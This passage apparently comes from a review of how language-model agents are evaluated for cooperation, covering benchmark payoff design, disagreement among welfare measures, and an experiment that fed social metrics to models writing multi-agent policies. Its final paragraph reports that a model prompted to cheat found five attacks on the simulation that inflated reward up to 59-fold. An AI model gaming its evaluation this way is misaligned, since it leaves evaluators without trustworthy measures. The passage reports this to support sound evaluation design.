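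The 90 percent figure depends heavily on which games and payoffs the benchmark contains. A language model generated the payoffs, and in all 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios its numbers make mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest total. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs without changing how each player ranks the outcomes, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67 percent of draws for Chicken, though most of these changes only broke a tie.

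Measures of team performance and fairness can disagree more easily in larger teams, because the gains of many members can outweigh one member's loss. Suppose everyone gets 3 if all cooperate, while an unequal plan gives one member 1 and each of the others 4. With two players, cooperation has the higher total, 6 against 5. With four, the unequal plan has the higher total, 13 against 12, but Nash welfare and the worst-off member's return are still higher under cooperation. With five, Nash welfare is also higher under the unequal plan, and only the worst-off member's return is higher under cooperation.

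Fixed roles also make disagreement more likely. In most of the benchmark's games, players who make the same choice get the same payoff, so an equal outcome is always available and often has the highest total. A team with a fast robot and a slow one may have no equal outcome that comes close to the highest total. The scenarios are also played only once, so an evaluator can't tell from them whether the same member gives way every time.

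Cobben and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their findings to carry over to larger and asymmetric versions of the games. Unequal roles may create additional problems. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), six language models managed a shared resource, and results were 29 to 86.7 percent worse, depending on the measure, when some players had more power than others. Symmetric games can therefore understate failure, but we can't tell from this comparison how often the welfare measures would disagree.

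### Showing social measures to a model that writes policies

An evaluator can also give these measures to whoever is designing the agents. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with language models that wrote a program for ten agents to run. After each trial, the model received the results and revised the program, three times in all. In one condition the results included only the average reward per agent, while in the other they also included efficiency (total reward per step), equality (1 minus the Gini index), sustainability (how late in the episode agents were still collecting reward) and peace (how many agents were active rather than knocked out by rivals). Both conditions instructed the model to maximise the reward per agent.

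The extra information helped most in a version of Clean Up in which agents lose a point for cleaning. It made little difference to efficiency in Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals.

| Game and model | Efficiency: reward only | Efficiency: with social measures | Equality: reward only | Equality: with social measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
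| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Gallego explains the difference by feedback aliasing, in which opposite mistakes can produce the same reward. In Clean Up, a low reward may mean that too few agents are cleaning, so apples don't grow, or that too many are, so the extra cleaning loses more reward than it brings in. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because the cleaners lose reward and the harvesters gain it. When the models were given these two measures, they wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose, but without them they wrote programs with fixed cleaning roles.

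The experiment can't isolate the effect of showing equality, because the model saw all the social measures together. Efficiency added no new information, since it is the average reward on a different scale. The benefit must therefore have come from the other three measures or from their written definitions. Each condition had only three runs, each tested on five seeds, and the ranges for Gemini's efficiency in Clean Up overlapped. Some of the equality scores are hard to interpret, because negative returns can push the index below zero. Gallego did not report the worst-off agent's return, so we don't know how much that agent gained.

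Social measures can also be manipulated. In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. It found five attacks on the simulation, some of which raised the reward as much as 59-fold while also improving the social measures. An evaluator should therefore calculate the measures from records that the agents' code can't change.
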